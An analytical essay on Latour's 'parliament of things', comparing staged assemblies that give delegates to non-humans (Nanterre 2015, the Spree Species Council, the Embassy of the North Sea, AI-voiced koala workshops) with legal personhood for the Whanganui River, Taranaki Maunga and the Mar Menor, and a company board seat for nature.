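In 2011 Latour described the parliament of things as "almost fully operational" at the UN climate conferences in Copenhagen, Cancun and Tokyo (he presumably meant Kyoto), where people spoke for governments and lobbies but also for ice cores, tigers, rivers and soils.

This overstated what the conferences do. A glaciologist can brief the negotiators in Copenhagen, but only governments negotiate and adopt the text. Latour soon stopped treating the parliament of things as already achieved. In a footnote to *Comment gouverner des territoires (naturels) en lutte ?* (2015), he admits that he had been looking since 1991 for the exact form it should take and a way to make it work. By then he had helped to stage one in a theatre, and artists, officials and campaigners have since held others. The organisers all had to make the same few choices.

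### Which entities get a delegate

From 26 to 31 May 2015, about 200 students gathered at Nanterre-Amandiers, a theatre just outside Paris, to rehearse that December's Paris climate conference. Latour started the project with Laurence Tubiana, France's ambassador for the climate talks. In the programme, Nanterre-Amandiers' *Le Théâtre des négociations* (2015), he argues that a theatre suits the purpose because it has always put non-human characters on stage.

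The final text, printed in Nanterre-Amandiers' *Résultats et conclusions* (2015), lists 42 parties. Twenty-five were states or the European Union. Seven were groups of people or organisations, such as climate refugees, cities and Indigenous peoples. The other ten were Amazonia, the atmosphere, endangered species, forests, the internet, the oceans, the polar regions, the Sahara, soil and "stranded oil assets", meaning oil that companies would have to leave in the ground.

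Latour wanted the delegates for soil and oceans to stop states from rushing into deals that harmed others, rather than lecture everyone about the environment. He also thought it essential to seat cities and Indigenous peoples, because otherwise the meeting would have split between humans and nature. By that standard, the stranded oil was probably the best choice on the list. Nobody who set out to represent "nature" would have invited it, yet a climate negotiation is largely about what happens to it.

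The Embassy of the North Sea, a Dutch organisation that grew out of a project called the Parliament of Things, also mixes living and non-living things. Embassy of the North Sea (2019) dates its founding to 1 June 2018 in The Hague and starts from the principle that the sea belongs to itself. Lisbon Architecture Triennale's *Whose Ocean?* (2025) gives phytoplankton, cod and shipwrecks as examples of what the Embassy wants to include, and Embassy of the North Sea's *Democracy in the Anthropocene* adds gas fields and fishermen.

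The Spree Species Council, which met in Berlin on 6 September 2026, took a narrower approach, inviting members of the public to each represent one of more than 150 species that live in or along the river (Berlin University Alliance, *Multispecies Assembly*, 2026). This gives a place to sponges and snails, which a delegate for "the river" would probably have overlooked. But a list of species leaves out groundwater and coal mines. Mining companies south of Berlin pump out groundwater, and much of it ends up in the Spree, so the river's flow depends on what they do. At the council, it was left to the delegates for two bacteria to bring up the mines.

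An organiser who has traced a dispute will usually have listed more entries than the assembly has seats. A reasonable rule is to merge entries whose delegates would ask for the same thing and separate those whose delegates would disagree. Two kinds of trout can share a delegate, but the trout and the floodplain plants need different flows, so they should have separate delegates. The rule also limits how far anyone can pack the meeting, since ten species that all need the same dam removed share one delegate.

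### Who plays the part

The delegates at Nanterre were students. On the first day, Latour told them that students are often driven by creative thinking and less bound by the political strategies that leave negotiators stuck (Brenner, 2015). This was a good reason to choose students, but it also suggests that professional negotiators might have behaved differently.

Each delegation consisted of several "entities" with conflicting aims. The French one included the state's climate ambassador, the nuclear company Areva, the city of Paris, French Polynesia and a network of climate campaigners. Brenner belonged to Algeria's delegation and spoke for the Beni Haroun reservoir.

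During a planning session, the delegates for endangered species asked Algeria to spend more on biodiversity. Brenner conceded that a bigger reservoir might divert rivers and dry out habitats, but insisted that people needed the water. Brenner said Algeria would shift some money to conservation if the species' delegates helped it get desalination technology or foreign funding.

That was sensible bargaining, but it is hard to see how it represented the reservoir. Brenner wanted to modernise the infrastructure and secure the water supply, as do the Algerians who drink the water. A manager from the water company could have made the same case without playing a part. The role was still useful because it separated water from the energy ministry, which would have preferred to spend the money on its own research. But organisers should check whether a supposedly non-human seat gives one group of people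 a second delegate.

Anyone could sign up in Berlin, and people who volunteer to spend a Sunday representing a water moss are likely to care about rivers already. Other organisers have recruited people with more at stake. According to Atmos' *What Happens When an Otter, a Crab, and a Damselfly* (2026), a council in Oppdal, Norway, earlier that year brought residents, farmers and politicians together to represent species such as the musk ox and the cloudberry. The British group Moral Imaginations ran it, and in 2023 had worked with the UK government's Policy Lab and the environment ministry's futures team on a council for the River Roding, where participants spoke for the grass snake, the reed warbler, the tufted duck and the soil.

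The Oppdal model is the most promising of these for a real dispute. The farmers who defend the musk ox for an afternoon have to live with whatever the municipality decides, and they know things about the land that a volunteer from the city doesn't. They may defend the animal badly, on purpose or not, but pairing each farmer with someone who has studied it would make a poor defense easier to spot.

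### How delegates prepare

During Brenner's preparation at Nanterre, delegations sat at five-sided tables, one side per entity, and drew arrows on the tabletops to show who depended on whom for money, water or support. The tables fitted together, so delegations could extend the map to their neighbours. Brenner found this crucial for planning. Artists also led stage exercises. Brenner enjoyed running around the theatre with eyes closed and a partner as guide, but was uncomfortable with the exercises that involved touching people.

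Each participant in Berlin received an envelope with information about the life of one species. The practice goes back to the Council of All Beings, a ritual that the activist Joanna Macy and the ecologist John Seed created in the 1980s. Envelopes are quick to use and reach every participant, but whoever writes the contents has a good deal of influence over what participants say the species wants. Organisers should publish the contents and let a rival expert comment on them before the meeting.

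Designers have developed more elaborate methods because they face a similar problem when they design a park for birds or a feeder for chickens. In *Understanding the Needs of Nonhuman Stakeholders in Design Process*, Yanlıç and Coşkun (2024) searched three databases and selected, from 2,008 results, 30 papers that used some method to work out what non-humans need. They were not attempting a systematic review. They found 17 methods, including the five below.

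| Method | What the participant does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Writes a profile of, say, a frog, using experts, fieldwork and published research | It loses differences between individuals, and people can use it to justify what they already wanted |
| Thing interview | Answers questions as a scooter, after studying photographs and records of its use | It depends on the skill of both performer and interviewer |
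| Umwelt-sketch | Draws a place as another species would sense it | What people learn may not reach the final design |
| Bird game | Competes for food in a park under rules based on how birds behave | Designers have used it only for animals |
| Noticing | Spends time with birds, plants or microbes and keeps records | What people notice depends on their background and beliefs |

Fourteen of the 17 methods help people explore another being's situation. Only three, all versions of the persona, help them turn their findings into something a design team can use. This shortage would be a serious problem for an assembly, because a delegate who has spent a week watching reed warblers still has to arrive with a position on the new weir.

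Twenty-three of the studies dealt with animals or manufactured things, but only five with plants, six with microbes and four with inanimate nature such as air or soil. Organisers will therefore find the least help with rivers, soils and gases, even though these appear often in writing about the parliament of things.

The strengths and weaknesses come from 17 papers in which researchers reflected on methods they had used. Many said that a method had helped them understand a non-human perspective. Yanlıç and Coşkun do not compare the methods for accuracy, so an organiser can't learn from the review whether drawing an Umwelt-sketch teaches somebody more about frogs than reading two pages about them.

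### Treating a tree as if it had aims

Cooper (2022), in *Would the Trees Dim the Lights?*, proposes using the "intentional stance", which needs no fieldwork or performance. This is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts how it would act on those beliefs and desires. The thing need not really have beliefs. People take this stance towards a chess computer when they say that it wants to protect its queen.

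Cooper advised the council in Queanbeyan, an Australian town near Canberra, on a "smart city" project with street lights that brighten when pedestrians approach. The team recommended considering non-humans in the design but could not tell the council's staff how. Cooper later worked through the case using published research, without participants.

The method worked for trees, which use light for information as well as energy. Street lamps disturb the daily and seasonal cycles that guide their growth. If trees were treated as rational agents, they would "believe" that growing in step with natural light matters and would "want" the right kind of light at the right time. Cooper concludes that they would argue for lighting that disturbs those cycles as little as possible.

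It failed for air because Cooper could not say what a particle of air would believe or want, or which air should take part, since air doesn't stay in Queanbeyan. Air quality is still a good reason to dim bright lamps. At night, a chemical called the nitrate radical breaks down some pollutants, but light destroys it, so bright lamps can leave the air dirtier.

The failure shows how little the invented beliefs contribute. In both cases the useful information came from published science, first on plant physiology and then on atmospheric chemistry. The stance turned the physiology into a demand but had no way to use the chemistry, which may matter more to the people who breathe the air. It also added a preference that no measurement can confirm, because the designer came up with the idea that the tree would object.

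Cooper acknowledges several of these limits. Non-humans may not behave like rational agents, a forest's interests may conflict with those of a single tree, and the designer's own outlook will influence the result. The method is best used to draft an opening position, which somebody who knows about trees should then try to find faults in.

### Speaking as the entity or about it

Delegates can speak in the first person, as the species they represent ("I need room to hunt"), or in the third person ("otters need room to hunt"). At a council in Berlin, they spoke in the first person. More than 150 people sat on a floating wooden platform, and speakers for six species took the lectern to argue for their proposals. The otter's proposal was to let the river spread across its floodplains again. Becca Warner, who reported on the council for Atmos, took part as a water moss.

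Speaking in the first person has a practical advantage because delegates have to ask for something, whereas experts who speak about a river can list its problems for an hour without saying what anyone should do. Having 150 first-person delegates also reveals conflicts quickly, because what suits the beaver may flood another animal's nest.

The drawback is that listeners can't question the otter itself. If the performer says the otter needs four kilometres of riverbank, listeners can't tell whether the figure comes from a field study or was made up, and asking may seem to spoil the occasion.

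Participants in the Parliament of the Loire, in France, mostly spoke about the river rather than on its behalf. From 2019, POLAU, an arts organisation near Tours, and the writer Camille de Toledo held public hearings at which experts on rivers, law and philosophy discussed how the Loire might gain political representation. De Toledo turned the hearings into a book, *Le fleuve qui voulait écrire* (2021). Speakers at a hearing appear under their own names, so others can ask how they know what they claim. But a hearing can go on for a long time without anyone having to say which trade-offs the Loire would accept.

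The Embassy of the North Sea tried a third format, a mock court. Dutch Design Week's *Ambassade van de Noordzee* (2023) describes the session, which was held in the Peace Palace in The Hague and closed the Embassy's first phase, from 2018 to 2022. The organisers called human and "non-human" witnesses to speak for different aspects of the sea, and a court at least has an established way to test what witnesses say.

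An assembly can get most of both advantages by holding two rounds. In the first, delegates speak as the species and make demands. In the second, they put the role aside and answer questions about the evidence in their own names. It would be better to schedule this change of role than to leave it to the delegates. At Nanterre, delegates sometimes stepped out of their roles without being asked, and the organisers took this as a sign that the delegates had grasped the problem.

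### When software speaks for the koala

Some designers have tried giving the role of non-human delegate to an AI system. *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (Tran, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 15 researchers in human-computer interaction, in three groups, explored how to include non-humans in planning for bushfires. Each group first chose a non-human and discussed, without any special technology, how to convey its situation. The two groups that chose gum trees suggested fire simulations, maps and timelines, while the group that chose the platypus suggested telling the story of a single animal's day.

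Each group then spent 10 to 15 minutes talking to a voice agent that spoke as a koala. Its designers had interviewed specialists before writing instructions for its identity, tone and knowledge. Afterwards the participants met the same koala as a three-dimensional figure, seen through a researcher's headset and projected on a screen.

Much of what they noticed was about how the koala spoke. It had an American accent and a voice that participants heard as female, and it tended to lecture. Because it was always listening, people hesitated to speak while it was answering, so they talked less to one another. The koala became the centre of the discussion, although it was supposed to be one participant among several. This is a more serious defect for an assembly than the accent, because deliberation depends on delegates answering each other.

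Several participants also thought the koala explained things but did not argue for anything. They said an advocate would ask questions, challenge people and adapt to the audience. Others doubted that one koala could represent all koalas, let alone the other species in a fire, and asked how anyone could check what it said. The on-screen figure made some situations, such as a koala crossing a road, easier to grasp, but one participant worried about turning animals into "Disney characters", and some preferred to hear from a ranger.

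The study was not designed to show whether the koala would improve a fire plan. None of the participants were there as planners, and no group planned the same response without the koala. The researchers have started a further study with people who work in the field.

In *AI-Generated 3D Environments as Speculative Mediators in More-Than-Human Design*, Pyae (2026) used AI to create places instead of speakers for non-humans. Five participants from a Thai university, three of them civil engineering students, walked across a campus bridge and noted traces of non-human life, such as bird droppings, insects and encroaching branches. They then described a better bridge, and a program turned each description into a three-dimensional world they could walk through.

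Even when the participants asked for equality between species, the program kept returning worlds with a human walkway down the middle and animals as decoration. Plants were lush and tidy, and nothing seemed to need maintenance. The participants noticed this, so the worlds were useful for prompting criticism. But the participants also began to rely on the worlds. One used the generated bridge to make design decisions, although all five knew it was speculative. The study had only five participants, one site and no comparison with ordinary drawings, so it can only suggest that this happens.

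An assembly that uses such a system should treat the people who wrote the system's instructions as the real delegates, because they can explain where the koala's claims come from and correct them.

### Whether the delegates vote or advise

At Nanterre, delegations representing the oceans and the Sahara negotiated on the same footing as those of France and China, which is much more than real climate conferences allow. Delegates worked in small groups on subjects such as energy and land, and a plenary approved the final text. Another delegate, writing in TriplePundit (2015), recommended that the real talks also admit non-state parties as negotiators when possible.

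The delegates without a country made the boldest proposals. Nearly all of them, and a few states, wanted to end carbon dioxide emissions completely by 2050. Brenner thought they could ask for this because they had no economy or population to answer for. Algeria, whose economy depends on oil and gas, refused, and other developing countries objected that they had not caused the problem. The final text allows fossil fuels to supply up to 40 percent of the world's energy in 2050.

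Some delegates wanted to give each ecosystem legal status and its own government. Brenner asked where an ecosystem ends, for instance whether the summer and winter homes of migrating birds count as one ecosystem or two, and what happens to a stream that dries up every year. The proposal passed only after its supporters agreed that national governments would have authority over the ecosystems' governments.

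These compromises are realistic, but they also show a problem with giving such delegates a vote. A delegate for the atmosphere can demand zero emissions without answering to anyone who would lose a job as a result, whereas Algeria's delegate has to answer to Algerians who might. A vote makes sense when the person casting it has to live with the result or answer to somebody who does.

An assembly can give a non-human's delegate useful powers between voting and merely being heard, such as proposing amendments, delaying a decision until a measurement is complete, or demanding a written answer from the authority in charge. The power to propose amendments needs a limit. Nanterre had a session called the "space of entities", where delegates from different countries could form alliances and draft articles together, and Brenner reports that it produced an enormous number of new groups and many proposals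 that repeated each other.

The Berlin University Alliance announced what it called a participatory performance in Berlin, where participants would deliberate and vote on proposals for the Spree. Such a vote can't bind a water authority, but it can show which proposals withstand comments made on behalf of both a beaver and a bitterling.

### What the seats changed at Nanterre

Several delegations at Nanterre, including those for forests, Amazonia and the internet, signed a declaration acknowledging that even the delegates for the oceans, the polar regions and the Sahara "adopted classic sovereign postures with specific interests and red lines", as states do.

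The signatories blamed the procedure. On the first day, the organisers handed out a conventional draft treaty to amend, and the delegates were soon arguing about wording. After an hour debating a proposal to restructure the talks, they returned to the usual format. On the third morning, a group walked out to work in another room. About half of the delegates wanted to continue with the legal text, and the chair gave everyone an afternoon to do as they preferred. Both approaches then continued through the night.

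This is the most useful result from any of the staged assemblies, because the organisers can't have wanted it. Adding new members does not necessarily change how a meeting works if its first document and its rules stay the same. An organiser who wants something other than a treaty negotiation should start from a map, a list of complaints or a set of measurements.

The final text ran to nearly 30 pages and included a 50-year moratorium on Arctic oil drilling, a legal status for climate refugees and a promise to limit ocean acidity (a pH no lower than 8.0). The last clause could just as easily have come from a small island state as from the delegates for the oceans. Keeping a log of who proposed each clause and who gave way would settle such questions with almost no effort.

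Exhaustion may also have contributed to the agreement. In *Under Pressure, a (Simulated) Climate Agreement* (Brenner, 2015), the same delegate reports that consensus came more easily once everyone was short of sleep, and wonders whether people had simply stopped objecting. Brenner found nothing particularly revolutionary in the result.

About 1,300 members of the public watched from walkways above the delegates. Tubiana planned to meet the students and set up working groups with her staff. That December, governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Its preamble mentions the integrity of ecosystems, including oceans, but the agreement contains no moratorium on Arctic drilling and does not give forests a seat. Everything in it can be explained without the Nanterre meeting.

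The meeting may have had more effect on the students, which is a success for a university but incidental to the purpose of a parliament. Latour and Tubiana had earlier organised a simulation with 160 students at Sciences Po, which led some of the students to found a think tank, CliMates. Many of the Nanterre delegates asked to join it or a similar group.

The Embassy of the North Sea plans to learn to listen to the sea, then to speak with it, and by 2030 to negotiate on its behalf, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Website Ambassade van de Noordzee*. In 2023 it founded the Confluence of European Water Bodies with two partners. By September 2026, the Confluence (2026) expected more than 40 rivers, lakes, seas, glaciers and wetlands from over 15 countries to have representatives in Berlin. Such a network can spread ideas and find allies. But with four years left, it would be fair to ask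 the Embassy which negotiation it intends to join and who has agreed to negotiate with it.

### How to test whether the delegates made a difference

All these assemblies could have reached the same conclusions without any non-human delegates. The participants were mostly volunteers who cared about the environment, and they received information that other people don't get. An organiser needs a comparison to separate the effect of the delegates from that of the volunteers and the information, and neither Nanterre nor the Spree council included one.

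Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues (2017) tested a similar form of representation in a Japanese laboratory experiment. Groups of three people chose between taking more money and leaving more for the next group. In some groups, one member had to speak for the people who would come later. Those groups chose to leave more 60 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others.

This suggests that a delegate for absent people can change a decision even when everyone knows the delegate is playing a part. But the absent people wanted money, just like those in the room, so nobody could dispute what was good for them. A delegate for a river first has to persuade the others of what is good for the river. The players also had only a little money at stake and no voters or shareholders to face afterwards.

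A council could run a similar experiment with non-human delegates. It could take a real question, such as how much water to leave in a river during a drought, and randomly assign volunteers to three kinds of meeting. All the volunteers would receive the same written briefing. In the first kind of meeting nobody would speak for the river, in the second an expert would speak about it, and in the third the same expert would speak as the river. Comparing the first two would show what a spokesperson adds to the briefing, and comparing the last two would show whether speaking as the river adds anything more.

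The sample size is the number of meetings, not the number of people, because participants in one meeting influence each other. The 150 people on the platform in Berlin therefore count as one observation. If the effect were as large as in the Japanese experiment, researchers would need about 37 meetings of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is feasible with small groups but not with a theatre full of students.

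Small trials with volunteers are still worth holding. They can show that a format is workable, turn up proposals nobody had thought of and reveal faults in the procedure, as Nanterre did. But they can't show how a planning committee would behave, or that the public would accept the result.

Most organisers will never run an experiment, but they can check whether their own assembly had any effect. A guide for organisers by repatterningcollective, in *Learning Session 3*, warns that a council's conclusions remain disconnected from real decisions unless they have a clear path into those decisions. The following signs suggest that an assembly changed nothing.

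- *Nobody had promised to answer.* Before the meeting, no minister, company or water authority had agreed to reply to the proposals by a certain date.
- *The decision reads the same.* A year later, the organisers can't point to a clause, a permit or a budget line that differs from the draft that existed beforehand.
- *The proposals were the organisers' own.* Everything the otter asked for was already in the campaign's leaflet.
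- *Nobody gave anything up.* No delegate, human or otherwise, accepted a result they had opposed at the start.
- *The report is about the participants.* It gives the number of visitors and describes how moved people were, but not what anyone with authority over the river did next.

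## How to give non-humans standing in law and places on boards

A water authority can ignore the proposals of a citizens' assembly, but it has to answer a lawsuit. Some countries now let people sue in the name of a river or a lagoon, and at least one British company has given nature a vote on its board. Most of these arrangements have a precedent in a law review article published nineteen years before Latour proposed the parliament of things.

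### Stone's three tests

In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed giving legal rights to forests, oceans, rivers and the environment as a whole. They would become legal persons, able to hold rights and appear in court through a representative. Companies, cities and states already have this status, and lawyers speak for them. In *Can the River Debate the Suburb?* (2026), Raffaele Sindoni adds that estates represent the dead and trusts represent the unborn.

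According to Stone, a thing has legal rights only if some public authority will review what people do to it and three other conditions are met.

1. Somebody can start a legal action on the thing's own behalf.
2. The court has to take injury to the thing into account.
3. Any remedy benefits the thing itself.

Under the common law of the time, a polluted stream had no legal rights of its own. Only a landowner downstream could sue. If a hundred owners each lost $100 a year, probably none would bother, and some might depend on the polluter for their living. In a lawsuit, the court weighed the owner's losses against the cost of stopping the pollution and ignored the harm to the fish. If the owner won, the money went to the owner. A factory that did $10,000 of damage to the stream but only $3,000 to its neighbours could pay the neighbours and keep polluting.

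Stone proposed that anyone who thought a stream was in danger could ask a court to appoint a guardian for it, as families do for relatives who can no longer manage their affairs. The guardian could inspect the stream, speak for it at public hearings and sue in its name. Damages would go into a trust fund to pay for repairs and legal fees. Stone suggested that the attorney general supervise the guardian, as with charities, because no human beneficiary would be watching closely.

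Stone answers the objection that nobody can know what a stream needs by comparing it to his lawn. He can tell when the lawn wants water, because the grass turns dry and yellow and loses its spring, and he is more certain of this than a government lawyer can be about when "the United States" wants to appeal. That is a fair answer about drought, but the ground stays a lawn only because somebody keeps mowing it, and a guardian might say that it wants to become a wood. Stone admits in a footnote that the larger the thing, the less certain anyone can be about what it wants. He also asks what should happen if a stream's guardian loses a case and another guardian sues the same polluter on behalf of the whole river. He would usually give the case to the guardian of the largest thing under serious threat.

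Such rights would not be absolute. Stone imagines a power station that saves a million homes a dollar a year each but warms the sea enough to kill a rare sea urchin. He doubts that people would give up the full $1 million a year, and suggests that the operator pay to establish a colony of the urchins elsewhere. He also thinks that rivers might bear liabilities, with their trust funds paying for flood damage.

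Stone wrote while the US Supreme Court was considering whether the Sierra Club, a conservation group, could challenge a Walt Disney resort planned for the Mineral King valley in California. The club lost because it had not shown that it or its members would suffer an injury. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, Justice William Douglas cited Stone in a dissent arguing that the valley should be able to sue for its own preservation. The club then amended its complaint to say that its members used the valley. Disney dropped the plan, and Congress added Mineral King to a national park in 1978.

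That outcome may help explain why American courts did not take up Stone's idea. In an interview with Common Home (2022), the law professor Hope Babcock said that "very little has happened with Stone's article". A guardian for the valley adds less when a court will accept a hiker as an injured party. It matters most when the damage happens somewhere people seldom go, or when everyone nearby has a reason to keep quiet.

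### The Whanganui River

New Zealand's laws arose instead from Māori grievances. Māori communities along the Whanganui River, on the North Island, began petitioning Parliament about the river in the 1870s and pursued a court case over ownership of the riverbed from 1938 to 1962. The explanatory note to the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* lists their grievances, including the removal of minerals and traditional structures and the diversion of the river's headwaters for hydroelectricity.

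The New Zealand Parliament made the settlement law in the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*. The Act defines Te Awa Tupua as an "indivisible and living whole" that runs from the mountains to the sea and has physical and metaphysical elements. One of the four values that set out its essence is a Māori saying that translates as "I am the River and the River is me". Under the Act, this means that the river's iwi and hapū (tribes and their subgroups) have an inalienable connection with the river and a responsibility to it.

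Te Awa Tupua is a legal person, and an office of two people, Te Pou Tupua, acts in its name. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, a government minister nominates the other, and the two sides jointly appoint both. The first holders were Turama Hawira and Dame Tariana Turia, a former government minister. The Whanganui Chronicle described theirs as a single role that represents neither the Crown (the New Zealand state) nor iwi. When Turia stepped down, the Crown and iwi named Keria Ponga to succeed her, as RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new 'face and voice' of Whanganui River* reported.

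The formerly Crown-owned parts of the riverbed now belong to Te Awa Tupua. The office acts as landowner there on the river's behalf, except where conservation laws give that job to others, and it may take part in official proceedings that affect the river. It also runs a fund to which the Crown contributed NZ$30 million. It must award that money as competitive grants, but it may spend the income from it on its own costs.

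Under the Act, nobody needs the office's consent to take, dam, divert or pollute the river's water, although the authorities may treat the office as an affected party when someone applies for a permit. Existing permits and private property rights remain in force, so Genesis Energy, the power company that diverts the headwaters, could keep diverting them after the river became a legal person.

Officials do have new duties. Some laws require them to "recognise and provide for" the river's status and values, while others impose the weaker duty to "have particular regard to" them. Either way, officials must explain in writing how they complied. A court can check the explanation, so an official who never considered the river is more open to legal challenge than before. Choosing the dam after considering the river may still be lawful.

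Another clause deals with a danger Stone had noticed, that people who won an order against a polluter might agree not to enforce it in return for money. In New Zealand, when an affected party approves an application, the authority normally disregards the effects on that party. For the Whanganui, it must still consider the harm to the river even if the river's representatives have approved the application.

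### Taranaki Maunga

Taranaki is a volcano on the west coast of the North Island, and *maunga* is Māori for mountain. According to RNZ (2025), Taranaki became the third natural feature in New Zealand to receive this protection, after the Whanganui River and Te Urewera, a former national park.

The New Zealand Parliament's *Taranaki Maunga Collective Redress Act 2025* opens with a statement by the eight iwi of Taranaki, who regard the mountains as ancestors. The Crown then admits that in 1865 it unjustly confiscated 1.2 million acres, including the mountain, and later ran the area for trampers, skiers and hunters while banning traditional Māori practices there. In 1978 it returned the mountain to a Māori trust board and immediately took it back for a national park. *Te Ture Whakatupua mō Te Kāhui Tupua and Taranaki Maunga* (2025), a guide by Ngāti Mutunga, one of the eight iwi, presents the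 law as redress for historic injustices.

The mountain and its neighbouring peaks now form a legal person, Te Kāhui Tupua, which owns the national park. An eight-member board speaks for it. The iwi's trustees appoint four members and the Minister of Conservation the other four. They must try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a decision needs three-quarters of the votes. With everyone present, that is six votes, so neither group of four can pass a decision without at least two members of the other group.

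The members may not divide into iwi and Crown sides. In 1News' *Taranaki Maunga finds its human voices* (2025), the chair, Liana Poutu, says that members do not represent iwi or the Crown there and should set those roles aside. The New Zealand Gazette's *Appointments to Te Tōpuni Kōkōrangi* (2025) lists Hemi Sundgren among the minister's four appointees, and he had signed the settlement on behalf of the iwi.

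This board has more control than the Whanganui office, at least inside the park. It decides jointly with the minister on applications for leases and other interests in park land, and it has a right to be heard in any proceeding that affects the mountains. It does not first have to prove a special injury, the requirement that defeated the Sierra Club. Outside the park, officials "may" consider the mountains' status but do not have to.

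The board's main early task is to draft a management plan. Waatea News' *New Leadership for Taranaki Maunga Management* (2025) reports that future plans will need the approval of iwi, who now have an equal say with the Crown. This gives real power to the iwi as well as to the mountain. The Department of Conservation still runs the park day to day.

### The Mar Menor

Spain chose a more open arrangement for the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon near Murcia. Fertiliser from nearby farms had fed algal blooms, and in 2019 and 2021 large numbers of fish suffocated and washed up on the beaches. Teresa Vicente, a legal philosopher at the University of Murcia, led a campaign that gathered almost 640,000 signatures for a citizens' bill, which parliament passed as Law 19/2022.

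The law gives the lagoon and its basin the right to exist, to evolve naturally, and to be protected and restored. It provides for a committee of thirteen representatives (three from the central government, three from the region and seven from the public), a monitoring commission and a scientific committee. The government took until February 2025 to issue detailed rules for these bodies.

Any person or organisation may go to court in the lagoon's name without waiting for the committee. Claimants who win recover all their costs, including those of lawyers and expert witnesses. This helps offset a polluting firm's financial advantage over a river's hydrologist, although somebody still has to fund the case until the judgment.

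Stone distrusted open standing. He imagined a Committee to Preserve our Trees losing a case and its members returning two years later as the Massapequa Sylvan Protection League. He preferred one guardian who would get to know a stream over many years and whose defeats in court would bind the stream. But a single guardian can be timid, or the government that appoints the guardian may also be the polluter. The Spanish combination of a committee and open standing is probably safer, provided courts can stop a badly prepared case from settling a question for everyone.

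Members of parliament from the right-wing party Vox challenged the law, but a majority of Spain's Constitutional Court upheld it in judgment 142/2024, of 20 November 2024. The court described the law as a move from a human-centred approach to a "moderate ecocentrism" and found this compatible with the constitution's provisions on human dignity and the environment. The ruling established that a Spanish legislature may make a lagoon a legal person. It did not decide how much fertiliser may reach the water, which the lagoon's recovery depends on.

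### A director for nature

Stone also wanted to change what happens inside companies. He proposed that the law require repeat polluters to appoint a Vice-President for Ecological Affairs, and that reports on environmental damage go to the board so that junior managers could not hide them. He cited a steel company that responded to a law against dumping mainly by telling workers to pour the oil away at night, when the coast guard could not see it.

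In September 2022, Faith in Nature, a British maker of soap and shampoo, voluntarily created a board seat for nature. The campaign group Lawyers for Nature helped it rewrite its articles of association (the company's constitution) to do so. Brontie Ansell, a legal academic and a director of Lawyers for Nature, was the first to speak and vote in that role.

The change to the company's articles of association matters more than the board seat. British directors must normally promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, while taking the environment, among other things, into account. But the law lets a company adopt other purposes, which its directors must then pursue. Once the articles include a duty towards nature, every director shares that duty, and nature's representative can remind the others of it.

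Nature's director still has only one vote, and shareholders can remove the director by a simple majority or change the articles back by a three-quarters majority. British companies do not have to publish their board minutes, so outsiders have to rely on what the company tells them about any disagreements with the director. The voluntary model also tends to attract the wrong companies. A firm called Faith in Nature has commercial reasons to appoint such a director that the steel company lacked.

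### The Avon charter

In Dahnoun (2026), *Giving rivers a voice*, a reporter joins volunteers testing a tributary of the Bristol Avon in England. The volunteers call themselves guardians, and their training is part of an effort to put the Avon Bioregional Charter into practice. Bristol City Council and twelve other local authorities have adopted the charter, which recognises the river's rights.

The motion is declaratory, so it states the councils' position but does not make the river a legal person. Councils cannot do that without legislation, and they do not control sewage discharge permits, which the Environment Agency issues. The charter's guardians therefore have no more legal power than any other resident.

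The volunteers can produce evidence. Eoghan Concannon, a freshwater scientist who trains them, told Dahnoun that official monitoring had shrunk over two decades, that the water industry's data had repeatedly proved inaccurate, and that one company might not fully monitor its outfalls until at least 2035. The volunteers test for phosphate, about half of which comes from sewage works. Good records could help a regulator or a future claimant, with or without the charter.

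### The cases side by side

| Case | Who appoints the representative | Powers | Money | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whanganui River | Iwi and the Crown, jointly | Speaks for the river and acts as landowner for part of its bed, but has no veto over water use | NZ$30 million fund, mainly for grants | Officials must explain how they considered the river; old water permits stand |
| Taranaki Maunga | Iwi trustees and a minister, four members each | Drafts the park plan and decides on leases with the minister | A company may hold assets for the mountains | Iwi must approve park plans |
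| Mar Menor | Central and regional governments and the public; anyone may sue | Court action in the lagoon's name | Winning claimants recover their costs | Lagoon has rights that the Constitutional Court has upheld |
| Faith in Nature | The company | One vote on the board | Whatever the company provides | Directors have a duty towards nature |
| Avon | Nobody; volunteers come forward | None beyond those of any resident | Free training from campaigners | More independent tests of the water |

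The last column is the weakest in every row because it lists new procedures, duties and measurements, but no refused permit, closed outfall or cancelled product that people can trace to the representative. Some of these arrangements are young, and a representative may prevent a bad proposal before anyone submits it. But the Whanganui office has existed since 2017. Its effect on the water would be slow because the statute protects permits that already existed.

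Legal personhood alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a river is protected. Better tests are whether the representative can block or delay anything, can be heard without proving an injury, and can afford an expert. The Taranaki board does best on the first two and the Mar Menor law on the third. A campaign that could win only one provision would do better to demand the power to delay a permit than legal personhood.

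### How these laws differ from Latour's procedure

Latour's collective keeps its membership open, whereas each of these laws names one river, lagoon or mountain range and protects it indefinitely. Under the Whanganui Act, if the river changes course across Crown land, the new bed generally becomes part of Te Awa Tupua and the old one can stop being part of it. But nobody can propose a new kind of member, and only Parliament could remove the river.

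Latour's procedure has no principle above it, so people who lose in one round can only wait for the next. Fixed membership gives them a right they can invoke in the meantime, but it helps only the entities that legislators thought of. The chemists who noticed chlorofluorocarbons in 1974 needed a way to put an unfamiliar gas on the agenda, and a law giving rights to the ozone layer could only have come after their discovery.

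Most of these laws also leave out artefacts. The Act that transferred the Crown-owned riverbed to Te Awa Tupua excluded roads, railway infrastructure and structures from the transfer. Latour would want the dam represented as well as the river, because it does as much to determine the flow. Stone said his analysis could extend to other things without rights, and mentioned computers, but he wrote almost entirely about natural objects. The law usually reaches an artefact through its owner, which works for a dam but not for plastic waste that can't be traced to anyone.

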